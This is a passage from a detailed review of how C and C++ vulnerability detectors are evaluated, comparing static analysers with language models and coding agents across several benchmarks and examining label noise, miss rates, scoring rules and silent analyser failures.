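The vulnerable and patched versions of a function have similar lengths, call mostly the same functions and use nearly the same words. A detector that relies on such features gives both versions the same answer, so it gets no pairs right even though it classifies half of the individual functions correctly. A detector that guesses, flagging each version independently with probability $p$, gets a pair right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%, and reverses it just as often. Correct pairs must therefore clearly outnumber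 reversed ones to show that a model can tell the versions apart.

After training on Big-Vul, StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% on Big-Vul but 3% on PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score to 18%. On pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, it then flagged only the vulnerable version in 2.3% of pairs, only the repaired version in 1.2%, both in 8.2% and neither in 88.3%. Overall, it flagged 10.5% of the vulnerable versions and 9.4% of the repaired ones, so the repairs made little difference to its answers. It probably flagged so few functions in part because vulnerable ones were so rare in its training data.

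StarCoder2 is now an old model, but PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired code are still in use. *Trusting the Tool* took 187 of them from 60 projects, on the grounds that a model that reasons about the code should answer differently for the two versions. However, the repaired version may have another flaw that nobody has reported, and a model that finds it is marked wrong on that pair. PrimeVul's selection rules also favour flaws that a developer could fix in one function, which may be easier to find than flaws spread across several.

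A model can also flag the right function for the wrong reason. In *SECVULEVAL*, Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues (2025) therefore label the individual statements that a fix changed. Their dataset has 25,440 functions and covers 5,867 CVEs. Because they could not grade the models' explanations automatically, they graded 300 samples by hand. A model got credit for identifying a vulnerable statement with correct reasoning, even if it also listed up to two unrelated statements or pointed to where the flaw causes damage.

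Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of five models, had an F1 of 53.9% for functions and 23.8% for statements. About 120 of the 300 functions were vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would have had a higher F1 for functions, 57%. Statement-level grading prevents a model from scoring well that way, but it is so slow that Ahmed and colleagues applied it to little more than 1% of their dataset.

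### Programs written for the test

Test programs with planted flaws, such as Juliet, avoid most of these labelling problems. *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach on a smaller scale, with 250 C programs that security experts wrote by hand, ten for each of 25 CWEs. In each set of ten, six programs contain one flaw and four contain none. The programs average 42 lines, and all compile.

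If a tool makes $n$ reports about a program, its score for that program is:

- $5 - (n-1) + b$ if the program has a flaw and one of the reports identifies it
- $2$ if the program has no flaw and the tool reports nothing
- $-n$ in every other case.

The bonus $b$ is between 1 and 5 for weaknesses on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, with more points for higher ranks, and zero for all others. The maximum total is 1,250, and a tool that never reports anything gets 200.

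Dubniczky and colleagues ran 13 static analysers, 10 language models and 2 formal verification tools, which try to prove whether a program can violate a given property. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool | Type | Flaws found | False positives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Language model | 126 | 73 | 977 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Language model | 148 | 166 | 956 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Language model | 83 | 337 | 417 |
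| ESBMC | Formal verification | 53 | 32 | 661 |
| CBMC | Formal verification | 18 | 0 | 536 |
| CodeQL | Static analyser | 45 | 49 | 634 |
| Semgrep Code | Static analyser | 36 | 70 | 541 |
| Cppcheck | Static analyser | 19 | 9 | 406 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Static analyser | 13 | 2 | 381 |
| CodeThreat | Static analyser | 24 | 1,101 | −692 |

OpenAI's o3-mini found almost three times as many flaws as CodeQL, the highest-scoring analyser, and a larger share of its reports were correct (63% against 48%). Using CodeQL as the reference for grading o3-mini on these programs would therefore mean grading the model against a less accurate tool. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because the flaws found and missed add up to more than 150 for every language model, although only 150 programs have a flaw.

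The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. A correct report earns between 5 and 10 points and a false one loses only 1, so the rule favours tools that report a lot. CBMC (100%) and the Clang Static Analyzer (87%) would rank above every language model on precision alone.

These programs leave out much of what makes real code hard to check. Each is a single file with at most one flaw, whereas a real vulnerability may depend on code in many files. When Dubniczky and colleagues joined several safe programs into one of more than 400 lines, the language models raised more false alarms. Most of the models also failed to reliably find a flaw that the team hid in the combined program.

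### Running the code

Running a program can show that a flaw is real. Researchers compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks to operations such as memory accesses and stops the program with an error report when a check fails. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, uses sanitizers this way for memory-safety flaws in widely distributed C and C++ projects. If a model writes an input that triggers such a report, it has demonstrated the flaw, so the grade does not depend on a label being correct.

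A crash proves that a bad operation happens on a particular input, but the mistake that caused it may be elsewhere in the code. In the networking library pjsip, a function checks the length of each part of a message but does not count a four-byte header. Three calls deeper, a copy reads past the end of the buffer and the program crashes. *RootSink* (Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 1,954 C and C++ crashes, including this one. In half of them, the developer's fix did not touch the file where the program crashed.

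To look for the cause, Sijwali and colleagues applied each block of the developer's fix separately and ran the program again. In 1,275 cases, a single block stopped the crash. Two reviewers examined 53 of the locations identified this way. One judged 68% of them to be the actual defect, and the other judged 92%. This uncertainty affects an evaluation that checks whether the model named the right function, but not one that only requires a crash.

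A crash also doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit the flaw. Researchers often pass the input to the code through a small test program called a harness, and the full application might reject the same input before it reaches the faulty code.

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) grades bug finding entirely by crashes. Its 77 challenges come from 43 projects, and 68 of the challenges are in C or C++, with the rest in Java. Each contains at least one confirmed bug. The model gets the source code and a harness, but no description of the bug. It has 100 turns and 30 minutes to write inputs that crash the code in as many different ways as it can. A crash counts only if three runs produce the same type of fault in the same functions.

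Sheng and colleagues do not require a crash to come from the bug they had on record. In *CyberGym*, an input succeeds only if it crashes the program before the fix but not after it, so a model gets no credit for finding a different bug that is still present after the fix.

Claude Opus 4.8 crashed 60 of the 77 challenges, Sonnet 4.6 crashed 50 and Haiku 4.5 crashed 35. Running Opus on the whole benchmark cost $193. Opus's overall score, 196 of 579 points, is harder to interpret because Sheng and colleagues weighted each challenge by how these same three models had done on it, which they acknowledge is circular. The 13 challenges that none of the models crashed account for 195 of the points, so the most any of them could have scored was 384. The benchmark doesn't penalise inputs that fail, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

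A model gets no credit on tests like these for correctly explaining a flaw if it can't work out the required input. *SWE-Test* (2026) has 60 tasks on 16 C and C++ programs, in which a model must predict an input that meets a set goal in the code. For the seven configurations tested both with and without feedback on their attempts, feedback raised the average pass rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. The best configuration in the whole study reached 55.0%.

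A run without a crash proves very little, because nobody can try every input and sanitizers detect only certain faults. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) tested fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, on five projects from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. After 24 hours on each harness, the fuzzers had raised no false alarms but had found relatively few of the vulnerabilities. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench*, no model triggered a crash in 13 of the challenges, although all 13 contain confirmed bugs.

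Researchers can also use execution to check existing labels. *VulValidate* (2026) had language-model agents run experiments on 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The agents confirmed 57% of the labels, corrected 19% and could not settle the other 24%. Two experts reviewed 581 cases and agreed with at least 90% of the confirmations and at least 92% of the corrections. Other researchers can rerun these experiments, which makes the verdicts easier to check than a reviewer's opinion. But the agents are language models, so they may make the same mistakes as the models later graded against their verdicts.

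### Confirmation by maintainers

A program's maintainers can judge things that a crash cannot show, such as whether the code was meant to handle that input. If they accept a fix, they probably agree that the behaviour was wrong. This doesn't show that the bug is a vulnerability, because maintainers also fix ordinary bugs. Sheng and colleagues relied on security advisories, fix commits, pull requests and issue tracker entries as confirmation. Issue tracker entries are the weakest of these, since on many projects anyone can open one.

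Confirming a reported vulnerability takes time because someone has to reproduce the problem, find its cause and agree on a repair, and many maintainers are volunteers. Much of that effort can go into reports that turn out to be wrong, as it did when developers reviewed Infer's alerts on OpenSSL. Evaluators who wait for maintainers may therefore have no verdict on many of a model's findings when results are due, and they can't count an unanswered report as a false alarm.

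### The reply from defenders of analysers

Defenders of analyser labels can point out that the most trustworthy alternatives are small. *CASTLE* has 250 programs, *FuzzingBrain-Bench* has 77 challenges and *SWE-Test* has 60 tasks, whereas VDISC has more than a million functions. Small samples give imprecise results. Opus solved 78% of the *FuzzingBrain-Bench* challenges, but if those were a random sample of similar bugs, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 86%.

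These collections contain only bugs that someone has found, and often only those that crash a program reproducibly, so they are not a random sample either. About 90% of the crashes that Sijwali and colleagues reproduced come from a collection based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, so they are mostly bugs that fuzzers can find. An analyser can look for flaws that don't cause crashes, such as hard-coded passwords and weak encryption, but its labels are also skewed, towards the flaws that its rules describe.

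Models may also have seen the answers in training. Security fixes are public, and the CVEs in *SECVULEVAL* run from 1999 to 2024. Sijwali and colleagues have fix dates for 1,898 reproduced crashes, of which only 118 were fixed in 2025 or later. Overlap between training and test data can inflate a score. When Yadav and Wilson retrained VulRepair, a model that repairs vulnerable code, it repaired 40% of the test functions at first, but only 9% after they removed the training functions that also appeared in the test set.

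Sheng and colleagues delete each project's history and cut off network access so that a model can't look up the fix, but they can't remove what it learned in training. An analyser avoids this problem because it can label code too new to be in any existing model's training data. New test programs would also solve it, and Dubniczky and colleagues recommend refreshing theirs periodically, but experts would have to write and check each new set by hand.

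## How many C and C++ vulnerabilities analysers miss

An analyser can label code that no model saw in training, but the labels have little value if the analyser misses most of the vulnerabilities. Published miss rates range from about 20% to 100%, largely because researchers have tested analysers on very different code.

### Known vulnerabilities in real C programs

Lipp and colleagues made the most detailed measurement, using 192 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 27 programs with 1.15 million lines of code. Of the vulnerabilities, 111 come from Magma, a fuzzer benchmark made by putting old bugs back into recent versions of seven codebases. The other 81 are original bugs in older versions of Binutils and FFmpeg. The analysers did about equally well on the reinserted and original bugs.

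The team ran Flawfinder, Cppcheck, Infer, CodeQL, CodeChecker (which runs the Clang Static Analyzer and a companion tool) and a commercial analyser they did not name. They turned on every check each tool had for the benchmark's types of vulnerability, including those off by default, so the misses don't come from cautious settings.

A vulnerability can affect more than one function. Under the most lenient scoring rule, a tool detected a vulnerability if it flagged at least one affected function, for any reason. The commercial analyser did best, missing 47% of the vulnerabilities. When a tool had to flag every affected function, the same analyser missed 64%.

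Both ends of the 47% to 80% range in the paper's abstract are for the commercial analyser, so the range is not the spread between the best tool and the worst. The 80% comes from the strictest of four scoring rules, which also requires the analyser to report the right class of weakness.

The open-source tools, which researchers use more often, did worse. CodeQL came second under the lenient rule, with 45 fewer detections than the commercial analyser. It missed about 70% of the vulnerabilities, partly because it produced no output for Binutils, which contained 59 of them. On the other 133, where it worked, it missed about 57%. An evaluator who treats a failed run as clean code gets labels with the 70% miss rate.

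Combining tools reduced the share of vulnerabilities missed. The best combination, which used every tool except Cppcheck, missed 30% when it had to flag only one affected function and 43% when it had to flag all of them. It also flagged 15 percentage points more functions than the commercial analyser alone, and about twice as many as CodeQL. These comparisons imply that it flagged roughly 30% of all functions, in a benchmark where known vulnerabilities affect 0.4%. Some of its detections were therefore probably due to chance, since a tool that flagged 30% of functions at random would be credited with detecting about 30% of the vulnerabilities that affect a single function.

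The tested versions date from 2018 to 2020. Infer's was the oldest because newer releases would not run on the old Linux system needed to compile Binutils and FFmpeg. Current versions have more rules and may find more vulnerabilities, although Tang and colleagues cite a test of 114 CodeQL versions in which CodeQL stopped detecting 21 CVEs after a version change.

The benchmark may also make analysers look worse than they are. Many open-source projects run an analyser during development, and a bug that it catches before release never gets a CVE, so the recorded vulnerabilities are partly the ones that analysers missed. The same selection affects any evaluation on released code, so the miss rates are a fair guide for that code. They may be too high for code that a model has just written and nobody has checked.

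*Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools and Large Language Models* (Zhou, Tran and colleagues, 2024) takes its 85 C vulnerabilities from the dataset that Lipp and colleagues built, so it does not provide independent support. Zhou and colleagues used most of these vulnerabilities to train and tune language models, which left about nine for the test. They report that CodeQL detected 44.4%, or four of nine, and that all five of their C analysers together detected five. With so few cases, CodeQL's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Three small fine-tuned models, including CodeBERT, found all nine, but each flagged at least a quarter of all functions, while CodeQL flagged 5.2%.

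### Why synthetic code gives higher figures

Analysers score much higher on programs with planted flaws. Lipp and colleagues cite an earlier result in which Infer found an average of 79% of the flaws in four categories of the Juliet test suite. Other evaluations on synthetic code report detection rates of around 80%, and 100% for some types of flaw.

The flaw in such a test is usually a single changed instruction, for example one that makes a loop read one element past the end of an array. The program around it is short. In a real vulnerability, a wrong calculation may cause damage many lines later, and only if several conditions hold.

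High scores on Juliet also depend on the choice of tool and category. Infer's 79% covers only four categories, whereas the three analysers that labelled the VDISC dataset did poorly on Juliet as a whole. Tools can also rank differently on Juliet than on real programs. In one study, Cppcheck beat Flawfinder on Juliet, but Flawfinder found more in the real programs, where Cppcheck was among the weakest tools.

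The unit of scoring can have just as large an effect. In another study that Lipp and colleagues discuss, a tool got credit for a vulnerability if it flagged anything in the affected file. Under that rule, Cppcheck's detection rate on real programs was 83.5%.

In their survey, Hermann and colleagues found that the creators of nearly all the analysers had evaluated them on custom benchmarks. A tool's published recall is therefore a poor guide to its value as a reference.

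### Newer analysers and language-model agents

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* gives more recent figures. Its C and C++ test has 110 known vulnerabilities of three types, all from real projects. For each type, the researchers chose the three repositories with the most cases, checked the cases by hand and made sure the code compiled. They ran CodeQL, Semgrep and the Clang Static Analyzer with the rules relevant to those types.

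The study also tested two specialised detectors, RepoAudit and KNighter, which build a language model into a fixed procedure, and two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which can search a repository and run commands as they choose. A detector got credit only if it reported the vulnerable point in the code, a stricter requirement than flagging the right function.

| Detector | Memory leaks (of 50) | Uses after free (of 25) | Null dereferences (of 35) | Total (of 110) |
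|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 3 | 0 | 12 | 15 (14%) |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 (2%) |
| KNighter with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 34 | 10 | 22 | 66 (60%) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 9 | 16 | 65 (59%) |

CodeQL was the only analyser that found any vulnerabilities. It found 15, and the 12 null dereferences among them came with 1,110 warnings of that type. Codex found 66, so CodeQL must have missed at least 51 of those. An evaluation that used CodeQL as its reference would therefore count at least 51 of Codex's correct reports, more than three-quarters, as false alarms. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may have even more correct reports miscounted this way.

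Although the researchers turned off internet search, the models may have seen some of these vulnerabilities in training, which would inflate the agents' results. The test also covers only three types of weakness in a handful of large projects, including the Linux kernel. The two specialised detectors did as badly as the analysers, so adding a language model to a tool does not by itself make it a better reference.

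### What causes the misses

Besides a rule for the defect, an analyser needs information about what a program's functions do, and large C projects often have their own functions for managing memory. In one of the missed leaks, the code allocates memory for a message with `nlmsg_new` and then returns early from an error branch without freeing it. A tool that recognises `malloc` but not `nlmsg_new` does not track that memory, so it does not report the leak.

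*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* tested this explanation by giving four of the detectors a list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory and changing nothing else. CodeQL's detections rose from 3 of the 50 leaks (6%) to 28 (56%). Codex went from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code from 80% to 96%. Most of CodeQL's missed leaks were therefore due to missing information about the project, not a lack of rules for leaks.

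Even with the list, CodeQL still missed 22 leaks. Its queries mainly track memory that a function holds in local variables. If the function stores a pointer in a field of a larger structure, the queries treat the memory as something other code will release. This prevents many false alarms but hides leaks in which an error path fails to clean up the structure.

Analysers can also miss vulnerabilities that involve calls between functions or files. A tool that examines one function at a time can't connect a missing check in one function to the damage in another. Lipp and colleagues suggest this is one reason for the low detection rates on the image library Libpng, where three of the seven vulnerabilities have their cause and their damage in different functions. The analysers also did badly on FFmpeg, the largest codebase, possibly because some tools stop when conditions are nested too deeply.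 Results were also poor on Poppler, the only C++ program in the benchmark, and Lipp and colleagues suspect that the tools support C++ less well than C.

Tang and colleagues traced the genuine misses they found to rules that did not capture the defect and to code that was never analysed.

Even a suitable rule can fail because of how its developers implemented it. Cui and colleagues examined 350 errors (80 misses and 270 false alarms) that developers had confirmed and fixed in three Java analysers, PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube. The most common cause, at 36%, was a case the rule's developers had not considered. Another 29% came from language features or libraries the tool did not handle, and 15% from faults in the underlying analysis, such as getting a variable's type wrong.

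Some of the misses involve simple code. One PMD rule is meant to flag fixed values that a class should store only once. It flagged a field set to `42` but not the same field set to `(42)`, because the brackets changed the syntax tree. Another rule flagged the condition `a > 8` but not `a > 3 + 5`. Cui and colleagues then altered test programs in ways that should not affect the result, and found 12 more misses and two false alarms.

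These percentages don't apply directly to C and C++. They combine misses with false alarms, and 71 of the 80 misses come from PMD, which has many rules about programming style. The collection also leaves out limitations that developers have never managed to fix.

An evaluator can't solve the problem by testing models only on weaknesses that the analyser officially supports. All six C analysers that Lipp and colleagues ran check for errors in handling memory and other resources. Together they still missed 32% of the 117 vulnerabilities in that class, even when an alert of any type in one affected function counted as a detection.

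### Functions without their programs

An analyser given a single function without the rest of the program usually can't build it, and can't look up the types, macros and other functions it uses.

In *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024), Ceka, Valecha and colleagues tested analysers on 165 vulnerable functions and the repaired version of each. The functions came from SVEN, a small dataset of hand-checked security fixes, and the vulnerabilities were null dereference, integer overflow and use after free. A tool had to report both the right location and CWE.

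CodeGuru Security, an analyser from Amazon, found one of the 70 null dereferences (a recall of 1.4%) and none of the other 95 flaws. Semgrep and SonarQube found none of the 165. Ceka and colleagues left CodeQL out of these three categories because it had no suitable queries for incomplete code.

The tools were still about 50% accurate, because half the functions are repaired versions and a tool that reports nothing gets all of those right. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy could miss how few vulnerabilities the analysers had found.

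The only Semgrep alerts that counted in these categories were two on repaired functions. An evaluation that used those alerts as its reference would label only those two safe functions as vulnerable. A model that answered every case correctly would then have a recall of zero, and its 165 correct detections would count as false positives.

Language models also do poorly on isolated functions. With the best prompt for each category, DeepSeek-R1 judged both versions of the function correctly in 32% of the null-dereference pairs and 26% of the use-after-free pairs, while guessing can get up to 25% of pairs right. Missing context affects both models and analysers, but an analyser's failures do more damage when its output is the reference, as in the LLMVul dataset.

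### Integer overflows in code that models write

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) report the highest miss rate for complete programs. They had five language models write 250 C and Python programs and checked these with COBALT, their own analyser. COBALT first searches for risky patterns, such as a memory request whose size is an unchecked product of two numbers. It then expresses the suspected flaw as a formula and uses Z3, a solver, to determine whether any values can make the formula true. Z3 found such values for 90 programs, 68 in C and 22 in Python.

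A typical C example requests memory with `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, where an integer takes up four bytes. The formula treats $n$ as an unknown 32-bit number and asks whether the product can be smaller than $n$. It can, because a 32-bit result starts again from zero when it reaches $2^{32}$. If $n$ is $2^{30}+1$, then

$$4(2^{30}+1) = 2^{32}+4 \equiv 4 \pmod{2^{32}}$$

The program allocates four bytes for more than a billion integers and writes past the end of the buffer when it stores them.

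Six tools, including CodeQL, Semgrep, Cppcheck and the Clang Static Analyzer, flagged only two of the 90 programs. Both alerts came from a Semgrep rule against the risky function `strcat`, which those two programs also happened to call. None of the tools reported an overflow in the size of a memory request.

Blain and Noiseux describe the 90 findings as "formally proven exploitable", but Z3's proof covers only the formula. The formula lets $n$ take any value, so the proof doesn't establish that an attacker, or any caller, could supply the dangerous one. A function that a model has just written may have no caller. A flaw that is possible in some imaginable program may not be reachable in an actual one, as with the "safe" functions for which Risse and colleagues constructed dangerous contexts.

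The example assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but on most current computers `sizeof` gives a 64-bit number, so the compiler converts a 32-bit $n$ to 64 bits before multiplying. The product is then 4,294,967,300 and does not wrap around. The program asks for about 4.3 gigabytes, which may fail or waste memory, but the buffer is large enough. The overflow is still possible on 32-bit systems, in code that stores the product in a 32-bit variable, or if $n$ is a very large 64-bit number.

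Running the programs could settle such doubts, but Blain and Noiseux tried this with only seven findings, which they picked themselves. Six of the attacks worked. Four were in C, where the sanitizer reported three accesses outside a buffer and one excessively large memory request, and the other two were a cracked password and an SQL injection. The tests passed the solver's values straight to the code, so they don't show that outside input could reach it. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes COBALT, so they have an interest in showing that other tools fall short.

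Some of the misses probably come from a choice about what to report. According to Blain and Noiseux, CodeQL's overflow queries look for a path from untrusted input to the calculation, or for a known unsafe pattern. C programs often multiply without an overflow check when requesting memory, and a tool that flagged every instance would raise many alerts on harmless code. A developer could still write a rule that flags these multiplications, so Blain and Noiseux go too far in calling the overflows "structurally undetectable" for such tools. The rule would need information about the callers to separate the dangerous cases from the harmless ones.

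This leaves the 90 programs without a settled right answer, and an analyser's output can't supply one. Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of the programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified the flaw in 70. The test included no safe programs, so it doesn't show how often the models would report the same flaws in safe code.

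## Whether alerts separate vulnerable code from fixed code

An analyser that misses most vulnerabilities could still be a useful reference if it raised alerts on vulnerable code more often than on safe code. Tang and colleagues tested this on 20,000 snapshots of 1,116 C and C++ projects from 2016 to 2025. Each year has 1,000 vulnerable snapshots, usually from just before a security fix, and 1,000 fixed ones. They ran CodeQL and Infer releases from 2021, 2024 and 2026, and one version of Semgrep with 170 rules.

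Under the study's file-level scoring rule, an analyser flags a snapshot as vulnerable if it raises at least one qualifying alert in the snapshot's changed files. Any security-related alert from CodeQL qualifies, as does any alert from Infer. Semgrep alerts qualify only if they come from the 61 rules with a severity of "warning" or higher. Tang and colleagues also ranked the snapshots by number of alerts to calculate AUROC.

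| Configuration | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% | 0.123 | 0.498 |
| CodeQL 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% | 0.208 | 0.501 |
| CodeQL 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% | 0.292 | 0.497 |
| Infer 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.066 | 0.499 |
| Infer 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 0.177 | 0.526 |
| Infer 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 0.145 | 0.498 |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 0.478 | 0.495 |

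The F1 scores range from 0.066 to 0.478, but every AUROC is between 0.495 and 0.526, where 0.5 means no separation. Apart from the 2024 release of Infer, each configuration flagged vulnerable and fixed snapshots about equally often.

### Why F1 can rise without better separation

When half the cases are vulnerable, recall $r$ and the false-positive rate $f$ determine F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

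If a tool flags both kinds of snapshot equally often, then $f = r$ and F1 is $2r/(1+2r)$, which rises with $r$. A tool that flags snapshots at random has an F1 of 0.12 if it flags 7% of them and 0.30 if it flags 21%. CodeQL's scores for 2021 and 2026 almost exactly match those of random flagging at these rates. Between the two releases, CodeQL gained 1,356 true positives and 1,376 false positives.

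Semgrep had the highest F1 because it raised the most alerts. One rule, which matches any call to the memory-filling function `memset`, produced 63% of them. It fired on 3,837 vulnerable snapshots and 3,932 fixed ones. Keeping only the rules for serious memory errors would not have helped much, since the main use-after-free rule fired on 125 vulnerable snapshots and 125 fixed ones.

Infer's 2024 release slightly separated vulnerable code from fixed code. Two-thirds of the snapshots it flagged were vulnerable, and its AUROC reached 0.565 on code from 2022. The 2026 release lost this advantage. Some of the difference may come from how Tang and colleagues selected runs. When Infer had completed several runs on a case, they kept the one with the most alerts in the scored files, and they did not measure how this choice affected each release.

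F1 can change even when a tool's ability to detect vulnerabilities does not. For the load balancer HAProxy, the 2019 and 2023 groups each contain one vulnerable and one fixed snapshot. The 2021 release of CodeQL had an F1 of 1 on the 2019 group and 0 on the 2023 group. The alerts behind the 2019 score were outside the repaired file, so CodeQL had not detected that vulnerability, and the drop is not evidence that it performs worse on newer code.

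The 2024 release of CodeQL had an F1 of 0.67 on the 2023 pair. In both snapshots, it flagged a line that checks whether an addition has overflowed, because the repair did not change that line. The repair made the program reject an empty `Content-Length` header. The alerts counted as one true positive and one false positive, for a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The 2026 release flagged only the fixed snapshot, so its F1 was 0, the same as that of the first of the three releases. None of the alerts concerned the vulnerability.

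### Where the alerts were

Tang and colleagues traced the alerts behind the largest falls in F1 within a project. Of 39 CodeQL alerts that counted towards the scores, 22 were outside the repaired file, 11 were elsewhere in it, and only six touched a line that the repair changed. Infer's alerts were usually in the right file (610 of 620), but only two touched a changed line. Semgrep flagged nine of the snapshots in this sample, but none of its alerts pointed to the flaw the developers had repaired.

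In one of those snapshots, from the XML library Libxml2, Semgrep raised 25 alerts. Seventeen were about `memset`. The other eight warned that the program used memory after a C++ `delete` had released it. But Libxml2 is written in C, and Semgrep had apparently mistaken `delete = cur;`, an assignment to a variable named `delete`, for the C++ operator. The snapshot counted as a true positive even though the actual fix repaired a memory leak in a different file.

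These counts don't apply to the whole set of 20,000, because Tang and colleagues chose the most extreme drops, which started from project-years with just two snapshots. Requiring an alert to touch a changed line is also a strict test. A developer may add a missing check many lines away from the damage that an analyser reports, so an alert outside the repair can still be about the vulnerability.

The tracing also exposed a fault in the benchmark. For some vulnerable snapshots, the list of changed files came from the commit before the fix instead of the fix. In 11 of 20 matched groups in the Semgrep sample, the benchmark scored the vulnerable and fixed code on entirely different files. In the music program MilkyTracker, for example, a function deletes an object and then calls two of its methods, a clear use after free. The benchmark counted this vulnerability as a miss for Semgrep, even though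 the file with the flaw was not among those scored.

Such a mismatch can push AUROC towards 0.5 even for a good analyser. Nobody has measured how common it is in the full set, so the results are stronger evidence about how a file-level label behaves than about what the tools can detect. An evaluator who labels code by whether its changed files contain an alert would learn almost nothing about whether the code came before or after a fix.

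### Fixed code is the hardest safe code

A security fix may change only a few lines, so any unrelated alerts in the rest of the file remain. One such alert is enough to flag both the vulnerable and the fixed version. Language models face the same difficulty on PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Analysers may be better at separating vulnerable functions from functions chosen at random from a project, because these differ in many more ways.

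The results of Lipp and colleagues suggest that alerts do separate vulnerable code from fixed code. The commercial analyser they tested flagged at least one affected function for 53% of the known vulnerabilities, while flagging roughly 15% of all functions. Random alerts would have caught far fewer vulnerabilities. Part of the gap may arise because a vulnerability that spans several functions gives the analyser more functions to flag, and a long function has more code that can trigger a rule.

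Alerts may therefore help people find risky parts of a program without showing whether the flaw there is still present. That is enough for deciding what to review first, but a reference label should change when a developer fixes the code.

### Labels that change with the version

The same code can get different labels from different releases of a tool. In the test by Tang and colleagues, CodeQL's 2021 release flagged 686 vulnerable snapshots and its 2026 release flagged 2,042. In the test of 114 CodeQL versions, which covered 3,993 CVEs, the tool lost 21 detections after a version change. Newer releases are not always better. Infer's 2026 release flagged fewer vulnerable snapshots and more fixed ones than its 2024 release.

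A label can change for reasons unrelated to the vulnerability. On a vulnerable snapshot of BlueZ, the Linux Bluetooth software, the 2021 release of CodeQL raised no alerts in the scored files and the 2024 release raised four. Three of the four came from a query about unchecked input that the older release's list did not include. The security fix added a limit to a loop in a different file. Upgrading CodeQL would have changed this label from "safe" to "vulnerable" even though the tool had not found the flaw.

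The CodeQL releases also read the code differently. The 2021 release followed a build of each project, while the 2024 release worked without one, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the version. To reproduce a set of labels, another researcher would need the rules and build settings as well as the version.

Analysers' scores also vary with the age of the code. Tang and colleagues compared scores on code from pairs of years, using the same projects and equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed snapshots. The 2024 release of CodeQL had a lower average F1 on the later code at every gap from one to nine years. The average drop was 0.03 for a one-year gap and 0.16 for a nine-year gap, although the nine-year figure comes from a single pair of years. Infer's 2021 and 2026 releases had higher average scores on the later code at every gap, so not all analysers do worse on newer code.

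### When a failed run looks like safe code

All 20,000 Semgrep runs reported success, but 78.96% of the scored cases came with a warning that Semgrep had failed to parse some of the code or that a rule had timed out. In another 109 cases, Semgrep scanned no files and produced a valid report with no alerts, as it would after a complete scan of flawless code.

Infer can fail in the same way. For a vulnerable snapshot of Slurm, which schedules jobs on computing clusters, the 2024 release raised 298 alerts in the file that needed repair. The 2021 and 2026 releases recorded no source files and returned empty reports. The study's scoring rule therefore counted the snapshot as vulnerable under the 2024 release and safe under the other two, which had analysed nothing. Even the 298 alerts were poor evidence, because none of them was on a line that the fix changed.

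On another BlueZ snapshot, two of CodeQL's 98 queries were still running after 12 hours. Tang and colleagues got a result in about a minute by creating a new database and using fewer queries. In that run, CodeQL only partially extracted the code for 312 of the 464 compilation commands. The run completed successfully with no alerts, but this could not rule out the flaws that the omitted queries look for.

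An evaluator who ignores these failures counts unanalysed code as safe and marks a model down for finding a real vulnerability in it. Tang and colleagues advise users to check for parsing and capture problems before they trust a lack of alerts.

Discarding every case with a warning or an empty scan would leave only 4,045 of the 19,744 scored Semgrep cases. AUROC among those cases was still 0.498. They may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that silent failures are not the main reason for Semgrep's poor separation.

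### How often alerts are false in ordinary use

Vulnerable code is much rarer in ordinary projects than in the ten-year study, so a larger share of the alerts in those projects is likely to be false. This share is the false discovery rate, which equals one minus precision.

Besides its test on known vulnerabilities, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* measured false discovery rates in recent versions of nine C and C++ projects or modules, including five parts of the Linux kernel, the image software ImageMagick and the text editor Vim. The researchers searched each one for a single type of weakness, either memory leaks, uses after free or null dereferences.

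| Tool | Alerts | Share judged false |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 6,774 | 86% (of 729 sampled) |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 345 | 86% |
| Semgrep | 40 | 100% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 74% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 22 | 9% |

CodeQL's 86% probably overstates the share of all its alerts that are false. It raised 6,345 alerts on the multimedia framework GPAC, and the researchers judged 76% of a sample of 300 to be false. Weighting each project by its number of alerts would lower the overall rate to about 77%. Most of the GPAC alerts concern calls to functions that could in principle return a null pointer. GPAC uses these functions in a way that guarantees they never do, so the callers don't check.

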